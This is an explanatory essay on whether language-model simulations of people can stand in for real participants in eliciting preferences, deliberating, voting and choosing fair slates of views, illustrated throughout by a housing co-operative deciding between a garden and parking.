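| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Their 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Just two difficult earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. Two easy choices raised the result only to 68%. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or worth much more on average, so the answers revealed little about how people differed.

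The main trouble with the instructions was how people wrote them. When Claude described each person's preferences based on their 13 choices, predictions from that description were right 73% of the time, about as often as predictions from the choices themselves. For 28% of participants, their own instructions worked better than their choices. But when participants were asked which of the two the agent should use, they picked the more accurate one 56% of the time, which isn't reliably better than chance.

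The test somewhat favoured choices, because the task was to predict more choices of the same kind. Members of a co-operative don't redesign their garden every week, so there are few past choices to learn from. Observed choices also depend on what was possible. A wheelchair user who never sits under the trees may not care for them or may be unable to reach them, and a model can't determine which from the behaviour alone. Behaviour can also reflect a habit the person would not defend, as with the environmentalist who drives fast.

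The co-operative could give each member two or three pairs of realistic plans to choose between, each forcing a trade-off such as eight more parking spaces or a step-free path, and leave room for comments. The choices would show how much parking a member would give up for access, and the ten wheelchair users could mention their route in the comments.

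## Can simulated people stand in for real ones in deliberation and voting?

The co-operative's members would normally discuss the garden before voting on it, and some would change their minds. So a model that correctly predicted everyone's current opinion could still predict the vote wrongly. Researchers have also tried to simulate the discussion, by giving several copies of a model different personas and letting them argue.

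### Six agents, three rounds

Jang and colleagues also had their Korean personas, which matched national surveys poorly, debate the survey questions. Each debate had six personas, with three starting on each side. In each of three rounds, every persona read the discussion so far and added one message. The researchers privately asked each persona which side it favoured before the debate and after every round.

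The debates appeared to go well. Agents responded to each other more as the rounds went on, and by the end each had given an average of 4.1 distinct reasons, up from 2.3 in its first turn. Between 35 and 50% of agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority.

To find out whether the agents were persuading each other, Jang and colleagues repeated the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier messages. The results were nearly the same. Asked whether to put the environment or economic growth first, an average of 5.7 out of six agents chose the environment whether or not they could see the others' messages. In five of the six models tested, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per group.

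The other agents had some influence. Individual groups differed slightly more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, mostly on the one question that had clearly divided the personas beforehand. A line in the prompt reminding agents which side they had started on had a much larger effect. With that line, almost none of the GPT-6-sol agents changed sides, and changes of position fell sharply in the other five models too. Debates in which nobody changed position scored at least as well as other debates on most measures of discussion quality, so a board reading the transcript could not tell whether any agent had been open to persuasion.

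### A real panel on two nuclear reactors

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They studied material from both sides and then met for three days. Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey records of 498 real respondents, chosen to match the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

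| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-6-luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 |

The agents started between 29% and 89% in favour, and with all six models a majority ended up for halting construction. In the real panel, 59% ended up for resuming it. The agents voted to halt even though every model correctly stated the panel's recommendation when asked directly, without a persona.

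The agents also gave little weight to their fellow participants. In a separate test, GPT-6-sol agents read an argument against their own position. 93% switched sides when the prompt presented the argument as the agent's own previous message, 75% when the argument had no named source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant.

The simulated discussion was much less extensive than the real one, which included expert presentations and question-and-answer sessions, so a longer simulation might come closer to the real results. But this difference can't explain the errors at the start, before the agents had read anything.

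The panel's steady percentages also leave out a large drop in undecided members, from 36% at the start to 3% by the end. Support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37% of the whole panel to about 57%, and opposition rose from about 28% to 39%. Many members formed their opinion during the process, so at the start they had no opinion for a simulation to reproduce.

### Finding arguments or representing a public

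*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports similar problems on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The evidence comes from 1,980 runs with five agents each, and two thirds of the runs included a discussion. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of quality, compared with 2.98 for people's. But the agents began with about a third as much disagreement as the human groups. People's views moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents' views stayed about as far apart or moved slightly further apart.

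Flechtner also looks at whether people's reasons fit their conclusions, since two people who weigh the considerations alike should rank the policies alike. Human assemblies improved on this measure by 0.099. The agents improved by 0.029 with the most detailed instructions, and got worse on contested subjects such as Swiss health care reform. In a small pilot, personas based on real participants' answers made the groups even more varied than human ones, but didn't improve the fit between reasons and conclusions.

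Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated deliberation may be better at finding arguments than at representing a public. These uses need different evidence. If a simulated wheelchair user says that parked cars would block the path, the board can check by measuring the path, whoever raised the point. But a simulation showing 60% of members coming to support the split is useful only if the agents change their minds as the members would. *AGORA* (2026) simulates stakeholders in transit planning to test how sensitive a planning process is to changes in its inputs, and doesn't claim that they behave like real passengers.

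Even the modest use needs more testing. Jang and colleagues could compare the agents' opinions with survey data, but they had no record of real people's arguments to compare with the agents' arguments. A simulated debate can add items to the co-operative's agenda, but members might still raise arguments that the simulation missed.

Discussion can also change a model's moral judgment without adding any information about the stakeholders. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six models, either alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. When this meant harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in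 groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch.

Human groups show a similar shift, apparently because discussion makes them pay more attention to consequences. The causes varied among the models. Some became more willing to break rules in general, and groups of Llama 3.3 became more accepting of some actions with worse overall results. Blocking a path is an indirect harm, so the shift might not affect the garden decision. But if a simulated meeting of the co-operative did favour the largest total, the board should check whether a single copy of the model had already given the same answer.

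### Predicting votes instead of collecting them

Other researchers skip the discussion and predict how people would vote. In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen could have a software agent that represents their preferences on individual policies. Citizens would no longer have to accept a party's whole programme or study every proposal themselves.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a test, first published in 2024, based on Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on data from half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, education and political leaning.

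The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models mostly did better than a rule assuming that people always choose their own side's proposals. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's policies over a policy he had not proposed, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices correctly, compared with 71% for the rule. The models were also right 65 to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, a case in which the rule makes no prediction.

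Predictions helped most when the researchers had few real answers. The researchers measured each policy's popularity by how often people chose it when it was on offer. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267. Adding predicted choices for about 50 others raised this to roughly 75%. When the researchers had real choices from a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions gained only about 7 to 10 percentage points.

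This is encouraging for anyone who can reach only a few people, though asking the other 50 would presumably have worked better. Also, the target was the 267 volunteers, who leaned left, rather than the population of Brazil. The models were more accurate for liberal and college-educated volunteers, and some gave inconsistent answers in more than 30% of cases when the order of the two policies was reversed. These models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

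A small sample can also miss a small group. If the co-operative asked five members at random, there would be a 58% chance that none of them used a wheelchair. The model would then have to predict all ten wheelchair users' votes from what drivers and gardeners had said.

### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred people

The board might hope to make up for unreliable simulations by running many of them. As Condorcet's jury theorem implies, this works well if the errors are independent. Suppose the members vote on a question of fact, such as whether the planned parking bays would block the step-free route, and each voter has a 70% chance of being right. With three independent voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

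0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Now suppose all the voters are copies of one model. In 60% of cases they all give the same answer, which has a 70% chance of being right. In the other 40% they answer independently.

| Number of voters | Majority right: independent people | Majority right: copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% |
| 11 | 92% | 79% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 82% |

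Accuracy cannot rise above 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 82%, however many copies vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds the same kind of limit in a more general model, where even a very large committee still makes mistakes if its members' errors tend to coincide.

The example assumes a correlation of 0.6 between any two copies' answers, which is realistic. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations from 0.53 to 0.97 among answers from the same model. Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of votes, where *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between them:

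effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

As the number of voters *n* grows, the effective number of independent voters approaches 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their votes. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that with a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 1.7. The formula describes how much a vote share would vary by chance, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy.

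Models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. The majority was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%), whereas independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. People's errors overlap too, but less. Kohli estimates that on three sets of such questions, ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent voters.

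Repeated votes from one model can still help if the model uses the evidence differently for each vote. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at city council meetings by three methods. Between 24 and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was more accurate than any single method.

The same problem arises when the votes are about what people want. *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which simulated voters produced less varied collective results than human voters.

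### Speaking for people who could speak for themselves

Better models may reduce all these errors. But even if a model predicted every member's vote exactly, there would still be reasons to hold the vote.

*The illusion of artificial inclusion* (Agnew et al., 2024) reviews 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models in research and product development. It separates practical obstacles, such as false statements and poor coverage of minority views, from a conflict between replacing people and the purpose of participation. Technical progress might remove the obstacles but not the conflict, because participation is supposed to provide both representation, which makes people's needs and views present in a decision, and inclusion, which gives them power over it. An accurate simulation could provide representation, but whoever ran it would keep the power.

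A prediction that someone would consent is evidence, but only the person's actual consent gives permission. Suppose a model predicts that a gardener would agree to give up half a plot in return for a greenhouse. If the board digs up the plot on that basis, it has taken something without permission, even if the prediction was right. The prediction could also be wrong, since the gardener might have bargained for something else or refused for a reason nobody expected. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about Rawls's veil of ignorance in 1973, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors act on what an unconscious patient would have wanted only because they can't ask, and they have to ask once the patient wakes up.

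People can also object to how others speak for them. If a neighbour tells a meeting that wheelchair users would welcome new parking, a wheelchair user there can disagree. But people may never see the answers simulated on their behalf. Luo and colleagues therefore want the people being simulated to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, see the results in plain language, and have a formal chance to contest them before anyone bases a recommendation on them. Someone identifiable must be responsible for each important choice, and whoever commissions the simulation should not control the checks on it. Otherwise, Luo and colleagues warn, a doubtful result can enter the official record and later be treated as established fact.

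Taking part can be valuable even when it doesn't change the result. The Korean panel's undecided members worked out what they thought by studying the question and discussing it. Members who lose a vote may accept the outcome more readily if they had a chance to argue their case. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) repeats a warning that simulated research can create an illusion of involvement while silencing the real stakeholders. A board that reports having "heard from" its wheelchair users when it has only simulated them could make it harder for those users to be heard later.

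Defenders of simulation reply that real participation often falls well short of this ideal. The proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed aim to speed up research, reduce its cost, widen the range of participants and protect people from harmful studies. Agnew and colleagues take these motives seriously, since many researchers cannot afford large human studies. Lin and colleagues add concerns about privacy and the difficulty of recruiting people. Participation can also be unrepresentative. If the co-operative holds its meeting in a room up a flight of stairs, wheelchair users may be unable to attend, and their views may be represented only by simulation.

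Another reply is that decision-makers already imagine the views of absent people. Board members think about what gardeners will say before asking them, and elected politicians do the same for millions of voters. Banning machine simulation would leave these private guesses in place, and people tend to be overconfident about them. Board members can at least correct a simulation that is written down.

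These replies give good reasons to simulate people when the alternative is to ignore them or guess silently, but not to replace people who are available. A board that could speak to ten members in an afternoon can't use the cost of a national survey to justify simulating them. If its meetings are badly organised, it should fix them, for example by moving an upstairs meeting to the ground floor. The comparison with politicians is also limited, because voters can remove a politician who keeps misjudging them but have no such power over a persona unless somebody is accountable for how the board uses it.

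### Parties nobody can ask

Simulation may be the only way to include infants, future people and animals in a decision. They can't tell the board their views, so the board can't be faulted for not asking them, but it also can't check the simulation in the usual way, by comparing it with their real answers.

Researchers could measure how well relatives predict patients' wishes because the patients in those studies could still state them. Flechtner uses similar evidence to question proposals for AI to represent people missing from a discussion. In one study of 24 citizens' assembly cases, 54 models averaged 0.18 on the fit between reasons and conclusions, compared with 0.34 for the real participants. Researchers can't measure how faithfully a model represents a future tenant or a hedgehog, because neither can give real answers for comparison.

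Another problem is that models learn about some stakeholders from text written by outsiders. This is true of much of the text about wheelchair users and all of the text about animals and infants. A model can write a moving speech for a hedgehog about losing its hedge, but the wording and priorities come from humans.

Observation can fill part of this gap. Animal welfare researchers let animals choose between two kinds of flooring, or measure how hard they will work to reach something. Parents learn what calms a baby. These methods elicit preferences, but only about immediate choices. A baby's behaviour can't show whether growing up beside a garden is worth more than having a car nearby for trips to the doctor. The co-operative could ask the same person 15 years later, but by then the decision would have influenced the answer.

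Future tenants are also hard to simulate, because the decision affects who they will be. Building the car park would make people with cars more likely to move in, while keeping the garden would attract gardeners, and either group would probably be glad of the choice the co-operative had made. A simulated "future tenant" therefore has no fixed person to match. The difficulty grows over longer periods, because large decisions can affect which people are born.

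Giving such parties simulated votes would also give whoever writes the prompt a great deal of power. If 400 people will live in the co-operative over the next 50 years and each counts as much as a current member, four fifths of the votes would come from one description of a future tenant, which nobody could show to be wrong.

A safer use of simulation is to list the interests that a decision might harm and then check the facts behind them. An ecologist can say whether hedgehogs could still cross the site, and a doctor can say whether exhaust fumes outside a nursery window would harm a baby. A named person can then argue for those interests and be accountable for how well they do it. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner. The co-operative could also ask a model for several conflicting accounts of what future tenants might want, and look for an option that is acceptable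 under most of them. Whatever their tastes, keeping the garden would leave future tenants more choice, because paving a garden is much easier than turning a car park back into one.

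## How can simulated viewpoints be combined by a fair rule?

A single description of a future tenant could dominate the co-operative's vote because nothing limited how much it counted. Since 2022, several research teams have designed systems that predict how particular people would judge a question and then combine the predictions using an explicit rule. The systems differ mainly in who chooses the simulated people and whether real people can correct the predictions.

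### Choosing a jury

In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning for tasks on which people disagree, such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. Developers usually train a classifier on the majority's label, which discards the judgments of outvoted annotators. Jury learning trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The user then specifies the jury's makeup, perhaps with extra seats for women and Black annotators, who are often the targets of online harassment. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their verdicts and combines them. In a trial, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

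The choice of jury can decide the outcome. If the co-operative drew a jury of 12 in proportion to its membership, seven drivers would outvote four gardeners and one wheelchair user, and parking would beat the split. A jury with four members from each group would choose the split by eight to four. Both juries are easy to defend, so a board could pick whichever one gives the answer it wants, although the members could see which it had picked.

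The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes ADEPT, a panel of about six personas, each with a moral outlook or a stakeholder's perspective, such as disability justice, utilitarian efficiency or frontline nursing. The panel debates rules for allocating scarce medical equipment and then votes by secret ballot. People can read and edit the text files that define the personas. But the votes measure support only among the personas that someone chose to write, so adding a second persona for efficiency could change the result.

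### An election with predicted ballots

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) present in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, predicts the votes of people who are taking part and can overrule it. The name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The system mediates between about five people who never talk to each other directly:

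1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts.
5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
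6. The participants criticize the winner, and the system uses their comments to produce revised statements for another vote.

Drafting new statements lets the co-operative consider options that were not in its table of utilities. If one member's opinion mentioned the step-free route, a draft could propose parking with a path along one side, and members could vote for it.

The voting rule uses only rankings. An earlier version of the system combined scores instead, using rules that ranged from adding up everyone's scores to counting only the score of the most dissatisfied participant. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that scores require questionable comparisons between people and reward anyone who exaggerates. The voting rule also prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting its vote, so it avoids the distortion that Halpern and colleagues describe in ordinary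 reward models.

### How well the Habermas Machine worked

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as the mediator, after some training, and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, and length affected the ratings, but participants still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

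This is a modest lead over amateurs. For a designer, the more useful finding in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* is that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The small, dated reward model, trained on people's real rankings, also did better than a much larger model that was only prompted.

The reward model had an easier task than most simulations of people, because each participant had just written an opinion on the same question. Participants also ranked the final drafts themselves, which limited the effect of the model's mistakes. But if the model wrongly rejected a good draft, participants never saw it and could not choose it.

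Participants' own views moved closer together. In the first of three main sets of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. Views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation by either a person or a machine.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced each statement. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the participants themselves more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

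### Is agreement the right target?

Much of the criticism concerns the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never thought discussion should be organized to produce consensus. Habermas argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to a newspaper article described in *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the tool gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation.

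Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective and didn't understand design choices such as the ranking method. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, so such trust could have raised their ratings.

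Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it fairly records their disagreement, without sharing every view in it. That is a good defence of using the system to sum up a discussion, but a weaker one of using it to make a decision. Nearly every member of the co-operative might endorse "the garden should serve everyone, with fair attention to parking and access", but that statement is too vague for a builder to work from. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* itself warns that optimizing for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements.

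A different voting rule could give minorities more protection. For a system like this, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) favours a rule that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they most dislike. Under such a rule, a wheelchair user in a group of five would have some protection against a statement that welcomed the car park. But if the group had no wheelchair user and nobody mentioned the route, no voting rule could protect it.

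### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single shared statement with a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a population. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that a language model predicts how strongly each participant would support each statement. A language model also writes the statements, searching for one that a large enough group would strongly support. The procedure adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the people it represents and repeats the search among the rest.

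People still have to supply their opinions first. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that mediation tools save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must read, write and return as the discussion develops. Building the slate also takes many calls to a language model, which is acceptable for a public consultation but too slow for a chatbot whose user expects an answer in seconds.

### A chatbot that consults a simulated public

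Simulation-augmented generation (SAGE) is meant for this situation. The model merges the answers of simulated individuals and discloses whom it consulted. It chooses the reference population, such as the adults of the user's country, and the user may be able to change it. The response also shows how representative it is.

*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* argues for SAGE on the grounds that different kinds of question carry different risks of harm. If a user asks whether a ramp meets building regulations, the main danger is a wrong answer. Whether military service should be mandatory has no settled answer, so the main danger is that the model will steer users towards a conclusion when it should be helping them reach their own. SAGE's designers therefore want the model to reflect the views held in society instead of judging between them.

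*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of this harm in real conversations by checking whether the AI introduces a value premise that the user hasn't endorsed or reflects values the user has already expressed. A model that told the co-operative's board "access matters more than convenience" would be introducing a premise. If it instead reported that its simulated wheelchair users thought so, the board could decide whether to accept that premise.

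Reflecting people's views back to them can still steer them, because someone chooses whose views to include. For the garden question, the reference population could be the 100 members, everyone who lives on the street, or wheelchair users across the city. Each choice is reasonable and would produce a different response. Showing the board who was consulted lets it question the choice, but only if it notices who is missing.

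Many questions about what to do also contain factual ones. People disagree about whether access matters more than parking, but there is an agreed answer to whether parked cars would block the route. If most simulated members wrongly believed that new parking bays would help wheelchair users, a model that faithfully reported their views would repeat the mistake and present it as the prevailing view.

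### What each group can claim

SAGE needs a definition of fair representation. Kraiczy and colleagues define it for *n* people and a slate with *k* places. Each person *i* gives each possible answer *o* a score, *r*ᵢ(*o*). A group of at least *ℓn*/*k* people makes up at least *ℓ*/*k* of the population, so it has a claim to *ℓ* places.

Now take any answer *c* that the slate omits, and suppose everyone in such a group *S* gives it a score of at least *t*. The slate must then contain at least *ℓ* answers that someone in the group also scores at *t* or higher. In symbols, at least *ℓ* of the selected answers *o* must satisfy:

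max over *i* in *S* of *r*ᵢ(*o*) ≥ min over *i* in *S* of *r*ᵢ(*c*)

Larger groups can therefore claim more places, and groups that agree more strongly can claim answers they value more highly.

The word "someone" makes the condition weaker than it first appears. With ten places, the co-operative's ten wheelchair users are just enough to claim one. Suppose one of them also drives and likes a driver's answer in favour of parking. That answer could satisfy the claim of all ten, and the other nine would be too few to make a separate claim.

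### Buying places with a budget

An algorithm that works like a shared purchase can always find a slate that meets the condition. Each person starts with a budget of 1, and each place costs *n*/*k*. The algorithm starts with a very high bar and gradually lowers it, and a person approves an answer once their score for it reaches the bar. As soon as the people who approve an answer together have enough money left, they buy it a place.

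In this example, ten people have five places to fill, so each place uses up two people's shares. Six people hold one view and four hold another, and each person has written an answer. Everyone scores their own answer 1. The six score one another's answers 0.9, the four score one another's 0.8, and each group scores the other's answers 0.1.

| Bar for approval | What happens | Places filled | Money left (the six / the four) |
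|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Each person approves only their own answer and can't afford it | 0 | 6 / 4 |
| 0.9 | The six buy three answers | 3 | 0 / 4 |
| 0.8 | The four buy two answers | 5 | 0 / 0 |

The slate has three answers from the larger group and two from the smaller. A majority vote would have produced only the larger group's view.

The guarantee holds because a group large enough for *ℓ* places starts with enough money to buy them. Suppose everyone in the group scores an omitted answer at *t*. Once the bar had fallen to *t*, they all approved that answer but couldn't afford it, so they had less than the price of one place left and had already spent more than the price of *ℓ* − 1 places. They can't have paid more than the full price for any place, so they had helped to buy at least *ℓ*. Each of those places went to an answer that someone in the group scored at *t* or higher.

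In the co-operative, ten places would cost 10 each. The drivers could buy five and have 5 left, the gardeners could buy three and have 5 left, and the wheelchair users could buy one. The two groups' combined leftover 10 would pay for the last place once the approval threshold was low enough for the remaining drivers and gardeners to approve the same answer, which might well favour the split.

With only five places, each would require 20 supporters, and the ten wheelchair users could not secure one by themselves. Kraiczy and colleagues leave the number of places to whoever uses the method, so this seemingly technical choice can determine whether a minority is guaranteed any representation.

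One of their examples shows the effect. They asked simulated Americans whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors when investing, and about 80% said yes. A group needs 25% of the population to claim one of the four places, so the opponents were too few to claim any. The method selected four answers in favour, all worded much the same. Filling the four places used up everyone's budget, so the opponents' budgets must have gone towards answers they disagreed with.

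Choosing four people at random produced two answers on each side, and a standard clustering method produced three in favour and one against. Both slates failed the fairness condition because they underrepresented a large group of supporters who closely agreed with each other. This result is correct under the definition, but a user who wanted to know the range of opinion would have learned more from either failed slate.

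### From eight billion people to ten answers

Nobody can simulate every person in a large population, so Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample is enough for an approximate guarantee. For a population of *N*, the required number of simulations is:

*n* = ln(2*kN*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *δ* is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, and *ε* is the extra share of the population that a group needs before it can make a claim. Because *N* appears inside a logarithm, the sample grows very slowly. With ten places, a 5% risk and an *ε* of 4 percentage points, a city of 100,000 needs about 5,500 simulations and the whole world needs about 9,000. (The paper gives the second figure for an *ε* of 3 points, but its formula then requires about 16,000.)

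Sampling loosens the guarantee. Kraiczy and colleagues represent preferences and answers as directions in space, and a person's score for an answer is the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the opposite. Sampling can make the guaranteed angle four times as wide. If everyone in a group scores an omitted answer at 0.94, an angle of 20 degrees, the slate only has to contain answers that someone in the group scores at 0.17, an angle of 80 degrees. For groups that score the omitted answer at about 0.7 or less, any answer would satisfy the guarantee. These are worst cases, and typical results could be much better.

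Even a thousand simulated people are too many to query while a user waits. The system therefore uses a model that needs little compute to predict the direction of each simulated person's answer, runs the budget algorithm on these predictions, and asks only the selected people to write a response. If the simulations were perfect and the system knew everyone's true preferences, it would select the same people this way as it would by asking everyone first.

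In practice, two kinds of error widen the guaranteed angle, by up to

2*α* + 4*η*

The fidelity gap, *α*, is the largest angle between any sampled person's actual preference and their simulation's answer. The prediction error, *η*, is the largest error the predictive model makes about those simulated answers. If *α* is 20 degrees and *η* is 5 degrees, the angle in the guarantee grows by 60 degrees, so the guarantee for the group that scored an omitted answer at 0.94 again falls to 0.17, before any loss from sampling.

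### Tests on simulated opinions

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the selection method on politics and personal advice. For politics, they simulated 310 Americans who had taken part in an online discussion of the 2024 campus protests, using each person's demographic details, written opinions, and votes on other people's statements. The discussion had only four questions, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 1,000 more on related subjects.

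For personal advice, they used 992 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A model trained on the forum simulated the forum's users from summaries of their posting histories.

In both areas, the budget algorithm met the fairness condition more often than random selection or the clustering method for every slate size from three to ten. All three did worse as slates grew. Kraiczy and colleagues suspect this is because larger slates must represent smaller groups, for which prediction errors matter more.

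These tests measure how well a few simulations represent the other simulations. They treat each simulated answer as the real person's preference, which sets *α* to zero. The earlier survey studies give strong reasons to expect a gap between the two. Simulated groups often underrepresent dissenters, so a slate can represent the simulated pool perfectly and still misrepresent the public.

In the Reddit data, for example, most real users who gave a definite verdict said the poster was not in the wrong. When a real user said the poster was in the wrong, the simulation of that user produced the opposite verdict 87% of the time, so most of the critical verdicts were lost before the algorithm began to choose. Kraiczy and colleagues say that simulations may be less accurate for some groups than for others, but leave open how the selection should allow for this. They also advise against using their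 method without accurate simulations, confidence estimates and a suitable interface.

### When someone has to act

Even if the simulations were accurate and the slate was fair, the model would still have to turn ten answers into one response, and Kraiczy and colleagues don't say how. It could open with the most common view, give both sides equal space, or write "most people think". Each choice could influence a reader, and the fairness condition doesn't cover any of them.

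For a personal decision, a range of views may be all the user needs. Someone who asks whether to lend money to a brother can read what different people would consider, notice a point they had missed and make up their own mind. A user who wants a recommendation might argue that choosing to take advice is also a free decision, as when a patient asks a doctor what to do. *Who's in Charge?* is more cautious and treats repeated requests for instructions as a sign that the user has handed over the decision.

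The co-operative's board has to get from a range of views to one decision. If it counts the ten answers as votes, it is taking a headcount again, with a sample in place of the members. It could instead ask for a system like one Rachel Freedman proposed in 2026, which Kraiczy and colleagues mention. In that proposal, a model writes several different responses and a voting procedure picks one, using separate scores for people with different preferences. This would give the board a definite answer, but the board would first have to choose the voting procedure, and in the garden case that choice determines whether parking or the split wins.

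Proportional shares also suit opinions better than facts. The wheelchair users would get one of the ten places, and they might say that the cars will block the only step-free route. If that is true, its importance doesn't depend on how many people have noticed it. A proportionate response would give the point a tenth of its space, and a busy board could easily miss it.
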